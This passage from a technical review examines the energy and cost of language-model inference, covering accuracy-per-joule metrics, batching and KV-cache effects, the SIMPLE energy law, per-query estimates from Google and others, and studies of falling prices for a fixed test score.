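| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.418 | 171 W |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues split the 5.3-fold gain into a factor of 3.1 from models and 1.7 from hardware. They split the 18-fold gain in accuracy per joule into 3.1 from models and 5.9 from hardware. The per-joule gain covers only the 16 months from April 2024 to August 2025, and the appendix describes measurements on data-centre chips such as the A100 and H200. The two gains therefore differ in period and equipment as well as in units.

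The model factor is 3.1, the rise in questions answered (71.3 ÷ 23.2). Everything else counts as hardware. The hardware factor is the fall in average power, from 293 to 171 watts, when measured per watt, and the fall in energy per answer when measured per joule.

This division counts energy savings from better models as hardware progress. If a new model gave equally good answers with half as many tokens, for example, energy per answer would fall by about half on the same hardware. Sparse models can also save energy. Chung and colleagues found that, on the same type of chip, a sparse Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) used 3.56 times less energy per token than a dense one with 32 billion. Software updates can save energy too. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) describes a year of such savings with the model and chip unchanged.

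Chip trends also suggest that hardware cannot explain all of the 5.9-fold gain. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies a gain of about 1.6 times in 16 months. This check is rough because it uses the chips' rated speeds, and their real efficiency in answering questions can improve faster or slower.

The smaller hardware factor also depends on the model. Qwen3-32B scored 69.5%, almost as much as GPT-OSS-120B, but drew about 353 watts on the same M4 Max. If Qwen3-32B had been the 2025 entry, accuracy per watt would have risen 2.5 times instead of 5.3, and the "hardware" factor would have been 0.83, an apparent decline.

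The study's power figures for the Mac seem inconsistent. It describes its accelerators as drawing 145 to 1,000 watts, and the 145 is presumably the Mac, since all the others are rated at 295 watts or more. Yet its results imply that the Mac's graphics processor alone drew 171 to 353 watts. If the Mac's readings are too high but the others are not, the true gain per watt is larger than reported.

Another weakness is that accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Accuracy on these questions is already 71.3%, so better models can multiply the model factor by at most another 1.4. Any further progress would have to appear as lower energy per answer, which the study credits to hardware.

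### When the ratio favours a weak model

Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly using 1,000 joules per question, and a weaker one answers 30% correctly using 100 joules. The weaker model scores more than three times as high on accuracy per joule, with 300 percentage points per kilojoule compared with 90. But this ratio counts only the electricity used to produce wrong answers, not their consequences. Suppose the user can recognise a wrong answer and pass the question to a large model that always answers correctly and uses 2,000 joules. The stronger model then requires less energy on average, at 1,200 joules per question (1,000 + 0.1 × 2,000) compared with 1,500 for the weaker one (100 + 0.7 × 2,000).

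*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) compares different limits on reasoning for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. The paper calculates energy use with a formula instead of measuring it.

| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Energy per answer | Percentage points per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | 89 J | 34 |
| 4,063 | 14% | 299 J | 47 |
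| 6,978 | 27% | 817 J | 33 |
| 9,510 | 38% | 1,472 J | 26 |

Accuracy per joule is highest at the setting that solves 14% of the problems, and it is higher at the setting that solves 3% than at the one that solves 38%. Few users would choose the 3% or 14% setting for mathematics, even though both use less energy than the 38% setting.

The same problem appears in the metered results of Saad-Falcon and colleagues. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require tools, Qwen3-30B succeeded 8.6% of the time and MiniMax-M2.5 16.4%, both on H100 chips. Qwen3-30B had nearly four times the accuracy per joule despite solving about half as many tasks. The researchers publish accuracy and energy separately for these runs, which is more useful than the ratio because a reader can set a minimum accuracy and then find the model that meets it with the least energy.

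### Which questions, and who marks them

The model factor also depends on the difficulty of the questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues sorted questions into levels by the smallest leading model of August 2025 that could answer them. On the hardest chat questions, local models' success rate rose from about 18% in 2023 to 93% in 2025, a factor of about five. On the hardest reasoning problems, it rose only from 3.3% to 4.7%, a factor of 1.4. Because the levels were based on what 2025 models could answer, the high 2025 scores on the easier levels are partly a result of the sorting method.

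Another language model graded most of the answers. For chat, this judge compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and a tie counted as correct. On half the questions, "accuracy" therefore means that the judge did not prefer the larger model's answer. By this standard GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5 81.9%, which suggests that the test measures the judge's preferences as well as ability.

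The study describes the judging inconsistently. One appendix lists GPT-4o as the judge, while another lists Qwen3-235B, which would have been comparing answers with its own. In a web summary with the same title, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues list GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparison models. They acknowledge that a judge's biases affect the results. The multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but they make up less than 4% of the collection.

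The study's best-known figure, that local models can answer 88.7% of the questions, needs similar care. It counts a question as answered if any of the 20 or more models got it right, while the best single model managed about 71%. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and if 20 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on about 88% of the ten-option questions (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real models do not guess independently, but the calculation shows how much choosing a model after seeing which ones were right can raise the score. The researchers acknowledge this selection effect when they compare local models with the three large commercial models they tested.

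### One question at a time

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one question at a time. They argue that this isolates the efficiency of the model and chip, and that it matches how a single user would run a model on a personal computer. Data centres process many questions in a batch, which spreads the chip's fixed power and memory traffic across them.

On a B200, running 64 questions together cut the energy per answer for Qwen3-8B from 6,449 joules to 548. The chip's power rose from 255 to 883 watts, so accuracy per watt would have fallen to less than a third of its previous value, while accuracy per joule rose almost twelvefold. For GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy per joule rose nearly twentyfold.

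In the researchers' own figures, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest accuracy per joule of the three models tested when it answered one question at a time, and the highest when it answered questions in batches of 64. This contradicts their conclusion that rankings stay stable as batches grow.

Batching also widens the efficiency gap between local and data-centre chips. The B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times better per joule than the M4 Max when questions were run one at a time. With 64 run together, it was about 28 times better for Qwen3-8B and 31 times better for GPT-OSS-120B. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* also finds that estimates based on conditions unlike those of a working service overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20.

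The study uses batches of 16 to simulate a shared service in which a router sends each question either to one of four small models on a Mac or to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. A perfect router saved 80% of the energy, and one that chose correctly 80% of the time saved 64%. The researchers attribute most of the saving to the smaller models rather than to the Mac. They did not simulate running the small models in batches in the data centre, which their other results suggest would save more.

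Other checks support parts of the study. Changing the software that runs the models altered accuracy per watt by 3–12% but left the rankings mostly unchanged. Perplexity per joule improved over time, as accuracy per joule did. Reducing precision from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5, and each halving of precision lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

### Independent measurements

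*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of energy use under conditions close to those of a real service. The latest version, by Chung and colleagues, covers 46 models that produce text, images or video, in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 chips. For language models, they measure energy use once the server is handling a full batch and divide it by the number of tokens produced. They do not report accuracy, so their results give energy use but not accuracy per joule.

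Their results for Qwen3-32B on one B200 show how much the task matters:

| | Conversation | Science problems with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Average tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 |
| Energy per token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J |

The reasoning answers are 11 times as long as the conversational ones, and each token takes about twice as much energy because long answers fill the chip's memory and limit the batch size. Across all the language models, reasoning answers use 25 times as much energy on average as conversational ones.

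The figures of Saad-Falcon and colleagues imply that the same model on the same chip uses nearly 11,800 joules per answer. That is over five times the benchmark's figure for reasoning alone, even though their questions include many ordinary chats. The comparison is inexact because the questions differ, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one question at a time, which probably explains much of the gap. Chung and colleagues criticise another energy test for the same practice.

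The benchmark gives a second check on the hardware factor. With the same limit on delay, the B200 used less energy than the older H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons, and the median saving was 35%. That is about a 1.5-fold efficiency gain in one chip generation, far below 5.9. Results for individual models ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more.

Lower precision also saved energy less reliably than the earlier study suggests. In batches of 8 to 16, 8-bit models used a median of 30% more energy than 16-bit ones, because converting the numbers takes extra operations and the chip is partly idle. In batches of 65 to 256, the 8-bit models used 11% less.

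### Physical yardsticks

Accuracy has no natural unit, so two 2026 papers try to base their measures of efficiency on physics. They start from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

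*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two ratios. The first is the number of bits of structure a system learns about its environment per unit of energy used. The second is the system's control over its environment per unit of energy used, where control is measured by how many distinct outcomes the system's actions can reliably produce. Landauer's limit applies only if the energy total includes the energy needed to prepare blank memory, because a machine supplied with already blank memory could in principle record information with almost no heat.

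The quantity of structure learned is rarely measurable, so they suggest using improvements in text prediction instead. Their example compares two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters:

1. The larger model needs 2.98 bits per token to encode a test text, compared with 3.44 for the smaller one. Over a billion tokens it saves about 4.5 × 10⁸ bits.
2. By the 6ND rule and an assumed 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, training took about 7.3 × 10⁹ joules for the larger model and 2.9 × 10⁹ for the smaller.
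3. Dividing the bits saved by the extra energy gives about 0.1 bits per joule.

This is more than 10²¹ times below Landauer's limit, but the size of that gap means little. Testing on a trillion tokens instead of a billion would raise the result to 100 bits per joule without changing either model. Takahashi and Hayashi accept that the number depends on such conventions, and recommend comparing only systems tested on the same data with the same uses of energy counted. The ratio can then show which training method gains more per joule. It also shows diminishing returns, because if the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^−α, the gain from each extra joule falls as C^−(α+1). With the original Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, using ten times as much compute reduces the gain from each further joule by a factor of about 14.

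Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, divides power by a weighted test score, roughly the inverse of accuracy per watt. He derives a minimum for this ratio from the number of irreversible bit operations, Landauer's limit and a factor for the hardware's inefficiency. He compares systems only at equal scores, so a weak model cannot rank higher just by using little power. He also proves, for an idealised model of problem-solving, that the possible saving depends on how much information a system already contains about the type of task. He defines that information by the length of the shortest possible program, which no general method can compute, so the theory cannot yet be used to rank real language models.

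## What sets the energy of one answer

Chung and colleagues found that reasoning answers used 25 times as much energy as conversational ones but were only about ten times as long. Multiplying the number of tokens by a fixed energy per token would therefore give the wrong total. A token takes more energy when more text comes before it, and less when the chip is producing tokens for many users at once. Both effects come from how the chip moves data as it generates text.

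### Prefill and decode

A language model answers in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in one pass. For each token, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the attention step will need for later tokens. The chip keeps these in memory, in the KV cache. During decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, every layer uses the stored keys and values of all the earlier tokens and adds the new token's own to the cache. Without the cache, the model would have to recompute the keys and values for the whole text at every step.

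A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can compute with them. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 295 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) compares this figure with the work in each phase. Decode for a single user performs about one operation per byte, because each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and contributes two operations per token. With a model of 8 billion parameters, fetching the parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes only 0.016 milliseconds.

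During prefill, the chip uses each parameter it fetches for every token of the prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 operations per byte, so arithmetic is the limit. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) expresses both cases with the roofline model:

**operations per second = the smaller of peak speed and (bytes read per second × operations per byte)**

A chip also draws power while it waits for data from memory. According to *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), an H100 serving one user drew an average of 684 watts during prefill and 293 watts during decode. Decode drew 43% as much power as prefill while the chip did a tiny fraction of the arithmetic.

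Decode usually takes most of the energy when prompts are short, but prefill can take more when prompts are very long. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) fits a straight line to measured energy and finds that each output token adds 1.72 joules. It also concludes from the line's small intercept that prefill hardly matters, but this inference is weak because the intercept is −6.5 joules and prefill cannot use negative energy.

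### Why serving many users together saves energy

At each decode step, the chip can fetch the parameters once and use them for every conversation in the batch. With 64 conversations, the chip does 64 times as much arithmetic with each parameter it fetches. At about 295 conversations, an H100 spends as long on arithmetic as on fetching parameters. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5, although each user then waits longer for each token.

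The KV cache limits this saving because each conversation has its own. Its size per token is

**2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number**

where heads are the parallel parts of the attention step and the 2 covers keys and values. For Llama-3-70B, this gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. The parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so cache traffic overtakes parameter traffic once the batch holds about 427,000 tokens in total, or 4,300 in each of 100 conversations. Adding more conversations then saves little. One conversation of 128,000 tokens also needs 42 gigabytes, over half of an H100's memory, which leaves less room for other users.

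Long text therefore raises the energy used per token in two ways: it enlarges the caches and limits the batch size. Together, these effects explain why Qwen3-32B used about twice as much energy per token for reasoning as for conversation. When Chung and colleagues used batches of 128 for both tasks, the larger caches alone made reasoning tokens take 1.5 times as much energy. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from the larger batches that short conversations allow. Adding a chip can therefore save energy if its memory makes room for larger batches. GPT-OSS-120B was limited to batches of 64 on one chip but could run batches of 2,048 on two, which used less energy per token.

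### The SIMPLE law

Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues combine these effects in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*. Their formula predicts the energy a chip uses for one request:

**energy = θ₁ d² L n_in + θ₂ d L R (n_in n_out + n_out²/2) + (θ₀ + θ₃ d L) n_out**

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of prompt and output tokens, d is the model's width, L is its number of layers, and the θs are fitted constants. R is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads. In older models R is 1. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, so an R of 1/4 means a cache a quarter of the size.

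The first term is prefill, the next is the cost of using the KV cache, and the last is the remaining cost of each output token. The derivation runs as follows:

1. Multiplying an m by k matrix by a k by n matrix takes 2mnk operations and moves mk + kn + mn numbers. The researchers apply this count to every multiplication in a layer.
2. For one token, the multiplications that involve parameters take 4d²(5 + R) operations per layer. If R is 1, that is 24d², twice the 12d² parameters in a standard layer, as the 2N rule requires.
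3. Attention during decode takes another 4d operations per layer for every token in the cache, and the chip has to read that token's key and value. When the model produces output token t, the cache holds n_in + t − 1 tokens. Adding these up over the whole answer gives n_in n_out + n_out(n_out − 1)/2, which is almost exactly the bracket in the law.
4. The researchers then dropped smaller terms and those with little statistical effect, and grouped the rest until only four constants remained.

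The constants come from a fit to measurements of 13 dense models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on H100 chips. Prompts and answers ranged from 64 to 4,096 tokens, with 1,000 requests for each of 49 combinations of lengths. One set of constants for all 13 models gave an R² of 0.969 and an average error of about 12%. When a model was left out of the fit and its energy was predicted from its dimensions, the average error was 13%, compared with 38% and 45% for two earlier general formulas. An older formula fitted separately to each model had an error of 2%, but it cannot predict the energy of a model nobody has measured.

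The law has no term for batch size. The researchers allowed 1,000 concurrent requests, so the constants describe a busy server. A person running one chat at a time would use more energy per token. All the data come from runs on a single chip of one type, with one serving program. The constants may not hold for other equipment, much larger models or sparse models.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the constants give 0.018 joules for each prompt token. An output token takes 0.025 joules plus 0.000034 joules for every token already in the cache, so the cache accounts for most of a new token's energy once the text is longer than about 720 tokens. The figure of 0.000034 joules is physically plausible, because the model stores 131,072 bytes per token, which an H100 can read in 0.039 microseconds, using 0.000027 joules at 700 watts.

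### Models of equal size

The law explains why parameter counts can be a poor guide to energy. For a prompt and an answer of 512 tokens each, it gives:

| Model | Width | Layers | R | Energy per output token | Share due to the KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 16 | 1/4 | 0.014 J | 48% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 1/6 | 0.015 J | 39% |
| OPT 1.3B | 2,048 | 24 | 1 | 0.051 J | 78% |

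OPT 1.3B has fewer parameters than Qwen2 1.5B but uses more than three times the energy, mainly because its attention heads do not share keys and values. Measured efficiency was also higher for Qwen2 1.5B, which averaged 49 tokens per joule over all 49 combinations, compared with 21 for OPT 1.3B.

Cache size can differ just as much between larger models. By Singh's figures, Llama-2-13B stores 0.82 megabytes per token, while the much larger Llama-3-70B stores 0.33. DeepSeek-V2, which compresses its keys and values, stores 0.07.

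Prefill energy grows with the square of width, so Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues call width the most sensitive dimension. But the parameter count also grows with the square of width if the number of layers is fixed. At equal parameter counts, the law predicts lower energy for wider models. For example, a model with 24 layers and a width of 2,048 and one with 6 layers and a width of 4,096 both have about 1.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. The law predicts the same prefill energy for both, but about half as much decode energy for the wider model, because its width times its number of layers, d × L, is half as large. This prediction is an extrapolation, since none of the 13 test models had fewer than 16 layers. Kaplan and colleagues had found that such changes in shape hardly affect loss.

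The energy use of sparse models has to be measured separately because it doesn't depend only on the number of active parameters. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more energy per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter version. The sparse model had fewer active parameters but needed more chips to hold all its experts.

### Long reasoning

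As an answer gets longer, energy per output token falls at first, because the cost of prefill is spread over more tokens. It then rises as the cache grows. Setting the derivative to zero puts the minimum at

**n_out = √(2 θ₁ d n_in / (θ₂ R))**

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and a prompt of 105 tokens, the minimum is at about 330 output tokens. Reasoning often runs to thousands, where doubling the length of an answer more than doubles its energy. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues combined the predicted energy with another study's scores on AIME, the school mathematics competition:

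| Output tokens | Problems solved | Energy per answer | Percentage points per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2% | 131 J | 15 |
| 3,515 | 15% | 312 J | 48 |
| 5,086 | 28% | 586 J | 48 |
| 7,330 | 41% | 1,125 J | 36 |
| 8,145 | 44% | 1,363 J | 32 |

As with Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy per joule is highest at a middle budget, where the model still fails most of the problems.

A smaller model can use more energy than a larger one of similar accuracy if it has to reason for longer. Qwen3-1.7B solves 46% of the problems, using about 11,900 tokens and 2,264 joules per answer. The 8-billion-parameter model solves 44% with about 8,100 tokens and 1,363 joules per answer, or 40% less energy. This comparison is an extrapolation, because both answers are longer than any in the data behind the law.

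### Agents

Software agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, usually produce short outputs from very long inputs. Each request may include instructions, files and the record of earlier steps. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues used figures from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, whose median agentic request had a prompt of 68,000 tokens and an output of 247. About 63,000 of the prompt tokens had appeared in earlier requests, so the service could reuse their keys and values, a technique called prefix caching. For Llama 3.1 8B, the law predicts:

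| Energy, joules | 5,000-token prompt | 68,000-token prompt | 68,000-token prompt, 63,000 cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 89 | 1,208 | 89 |
| KV cache during decode | 43 | 574 | 574 |
| Other decode | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 138 | 1,788 | 669 |

The agentic request uses 13 times as much energy as the one with the shorter prompt, or 4.8 times with caching. Caching removes most of the prefill, but the chip still has to read the keys and values of all 68,000 tokens for each new token it produces. One more output token takes 2.35 joules, compared with 0.20 after the shorter prompt.

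The comparison depends heavily on what counts as an ordinary request. A 5,000-token prompt is long for a chat. The same paper reports median chat prompts of 750 to 1,050 tokens, with outputs of 80 to 105. The law gives about 21 joules for a request with 900 input tokens and 90 output tokens. The agentic request uses about 85 times that much energy without caching and about 32 times with it.

Even these ratios may be too low, because the law makes prefill energy proportional to prompt length. In attention, every prompt token also interacts with the tokens before it, so that work grows with the square of the length. By the researchers' own count, attention at 68,000 tokens takes about three times as many operations as the rest of the prefill, or about half that if the software skips the unneeded pairs. Caching does not remove the problem, since the 5,000 new tokens still have to attend to the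 63,000 old ones. Epoch AI's 2025 *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates that a GPT-4o query uses around 2.5 watt-hours with 10,000 input tokens and almost 40 with 100,000, a sixteenfold rise for ten times the text. Better methods for long inputs could reduce this considerably.

### Estimates for commercial services

Operators of commercial services rarely publish the dimensions of their models, so outsiders cannot simply apply a law like SIMPLE. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy Use of AI Inference*, work from the power and speed of a whole server instead:

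**energy per query = server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second × overhead**

A server that draws 7,000 watts and produces 2,300 tokens per second uses about 3 joules per token, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 0.25 watt-hours. An overhead of 1.2 raises this to about 0.3 watt-hours, where overhead is the electricity used by the whole data centre divided by the electricity used by its computers.

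Researchers at Microsoft estimated the energy used per query by drawing 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and overhead for open models with more than 200 billion parameters on H100 servers. With a median answer of 300 tokens, the median estimate was 0.34 watt-hours, and half of the estimates fell between 0.18 and 0.67. For queries with about 15 times as many tokens, the median estimate was 4.32 watt-hours. The later version of the study, published in *Joule* as *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, lowers these medians to 0.31 and 3.91.

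In both versions, an answer with about 15 times as many tokens uses only 13 times as much energy, whereas Chung and colleagues found that energy rose faster than the number of tokens. Much of this disagreement comes from Oviedo and colleagues' assumption that speed stays constant beyond 4,000 tokens, the longest answers covered by the speed data. A growing cache slows real servers down. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption probably makes their estimate for long answers too low.

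Google reports that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025 (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025). Of this, the AI chips used 0.14, the servers' ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle backup machines 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres gives 0.10, so figures for the same service can differ by a factor of 2.4 depending on which equipment and data centres are counted.

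OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 essay that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (quoted in Willison, 2025). Elsworth and colleagues point out that he did not explain what the figure includes. Its match with the first estimate by Oviedo and colleagues therefore only weakly supports either number. Among the companies in Earth911's *Your AI Carbon Footprint*, only Google and OpenAI had disclosed energy per query.

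For comparison, the table below includes Epoch AI's estimate from *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

| Source | Query | Watt-hours | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues, narrow method | median Gemini text prompt | 0.10 | AI chips in the most efficient data centres |
| Elsworth and colleagues, full method | median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | servers, idle machines and cooling |
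| *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* | median, about 300 output tokens | 0.31 | servers and cooling, but not idle machines |
| Altman, quoted by Willison | average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | not stated |
| Ostrovsky | 100-word message to a free chatbot | about 0.6 | use, plus a share of development |

Google calculates its median energy per prompt in an unusual way. Elsworth and colleagues rank the company's models by average energy per prompt, find the model that serves the middle prompt, and report that model's average. This median fell 33-fold in a year, which implies it was nearly 8 watt-hours in May 2024. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. Part of the fall could come from moving most users to a smaller model, and the study does not control for answer quality.

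A median also gives little weight to long queries. In the *Joule* version, a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each, more than twice the median. The average is higher partly because a few long answers raise it and partly because the total allows for networking, spare servers and uneven demand. If a tenth of the queries involve long reasoning, the daily total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and those queries use about 60% of it.

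## The price of reaching a fixed test score

Few companies publish the energy their models use, but nearly all publish a price per token. Multiplying that price by the number of tokens a model uses on a test gives the cost of running the test. Using such costs, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first version posted November 2025) estimates that the price of a fixed score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the price of running the best model available rises by a factor of 3 to 18.

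### From token prices to the price of a test

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, lists what providers charge for each one, but its old prices are hard to get. Gundlach and colleagues recovered them from Internet Archive copies of its pages, dating from April 2024 to November 2025, and used the lowest price any provider charged for each model. To calculate the cost of a test, they combined these prices with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model read and wrote. For example, a model that reads 100,000 tokens at $1 per million and writes a million at $5 per million costs $5.10 to test. Reasoning tokens count too, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it reasons at length.

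The study covers three tests: GPQA Diamond (science questions), practice versions of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software). Each price change counts as a new data point. GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models, but SWE-bench Verified has only 21 points from 19 models.

For each test, the researchers fitted this equation:

**log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time**

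The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)). On this scale, going from 50% to 73% counts as much as going from 73% to 88%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

The main sample leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer would have little reason to choose it. The table gives the yearly factor by which prices fell, with 90% intervals in brackets.

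| Test | Best-value models | Best-value open models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| AIME practice tests | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

The headline range of 5 to 10 comes from the first column. The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes 1, so the data are compatible with no fall in price.

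The filter produces some of the trend by itself, as it does for the record densities in the densing law. Gundlach and colleagues suggest another reason why prices fall more slowly among all models: many developers aim for things other than a cheap score on these tests, such as speed.

However, the estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year may be too low for the best-value models, because it depends on which variable the regression predicts. The researchers also predicted score from price and date. Among best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the score rose by 0.68 logits a year at a fixed price and by 0.57 logits for each tenfold increase in price (the reported fits imply that the unit is a factor of ten). These coefficients imply that the price of a fixed score fell about 16-fold a year, three times the main estimate. The same calculation for AIME gives roughly 30-fold. Ordinary regression treats all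 the scatter as error in the variable it predicts, so the true rate probably lies between the results of the two regressions.

A single rate also leaves out the large difference between score levels. The researchers grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and found that the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

### What remains after hardware and competition

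Anyone with suitable chips can run an open model, so providers compete on price and cannot charge much more than their costs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the price of open models as a rough measure of their running cost. They divided the yearly price falls, which were factors of 4.6 and 4.7, by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, leaving 3.2 and 3.3. They interpret this factor of about 3 as algorithmic progress, which includes better training data, distillation and sparse models.

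On AIME, prices fell 2.5 times as fast for all best-value models as for the open ones, but on GPQA Diamond they fell only 1.2 times as fast. The researchers attribute the faster fall in closed-model prices to competition, which forces companies to accept lower margins. The size of that effect is very uncertain because the intervals are so wide.

The factor of 3 also depends on how the models are filtered. Among all open models, the hardware-adjusted factor is 1.9 on AIME and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, where a value below 1 means costs rose. The hardware adjustment may also be slightly too large. The researchers assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. Using 23% would raise the remaining factor to about 3.5.

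They note that the yearly fall in cost they found is similar in size to the 3.1-fold gain from models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported. The similarity means little, because the 3.1-fold gain is a rise in accuracy over two years.

An earlier post by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues is a better check. It used mid-2025 prices per token for both old and new models, so every model ran on current hardware and no adjustment was needed. For open models, regression showed the price of reaching a fixed score falling by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. Fitting separate lines to three score levels gave an average factor of about 12, so the estimate evidently depends as much on the method as on the data.

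### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI had earlier reported much faster price falls, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For each target score, its researchers took the models that reached it at a lower price per token than any earlier model had, then fitted a line to log price against date. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and they put its score on GPQA Diamond at 33%. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, scored 53% and cost $0.12, a 312-fold fall in price in 21 months. The 900-fold rate, for matching GPT-4o's score on the same test, comes from four models released within seven months.

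Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. They count all the tokens a model uses, they start in 2024 and so miss a possible steep fall in prices before then, and they have almost ten times as many models per test. Epoch AI's checks cast some doubt on the first two reasons. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a whole test had fallen about as fast as the price per token, with the largest gap being between 200-fold and 400-fold a year. However, its price trends excluded reasoning models, whose long answers matter most in this comparison. Starting in 2024 also made Epoch AI's trends faster, raising the median from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. The fall may have slowed later in 2025, after Epoch AI's data ended.

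Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of target scores. Epoch AI mostly tracked scores that were records when a model first reached them, while Gundlach and colleagues fitted one rate to strong and weak models together. Their figure for the highest-scoring group, 31-fold a year, is not far from Epoch AI's median.

Epoch AI has since moved closer to the lower estimate. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. It describes the earlier study as less than ideal evidence because that study omitted reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to contaminated tests. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold,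 so the price per token must have nearly tripled.

Raw token prices can also understate how fast a fixed score gets cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which is less than a twofold fall each year. Those rates compare models in the same part of the market, whatever their ability. The price of a fixed score falls faster because buyers can switch to a cheaper type of model once it reaches that score.

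### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measured the expected cost of one correct answer:

**cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt succeeds**

An attempt that costs 10 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of 40 cents, if attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct answer. For each problem, the researchers took the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models and a human expert, then averaged over the test. Between May 2024 and February 2025, this average halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME. Those rates are equivalent to falling 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year.

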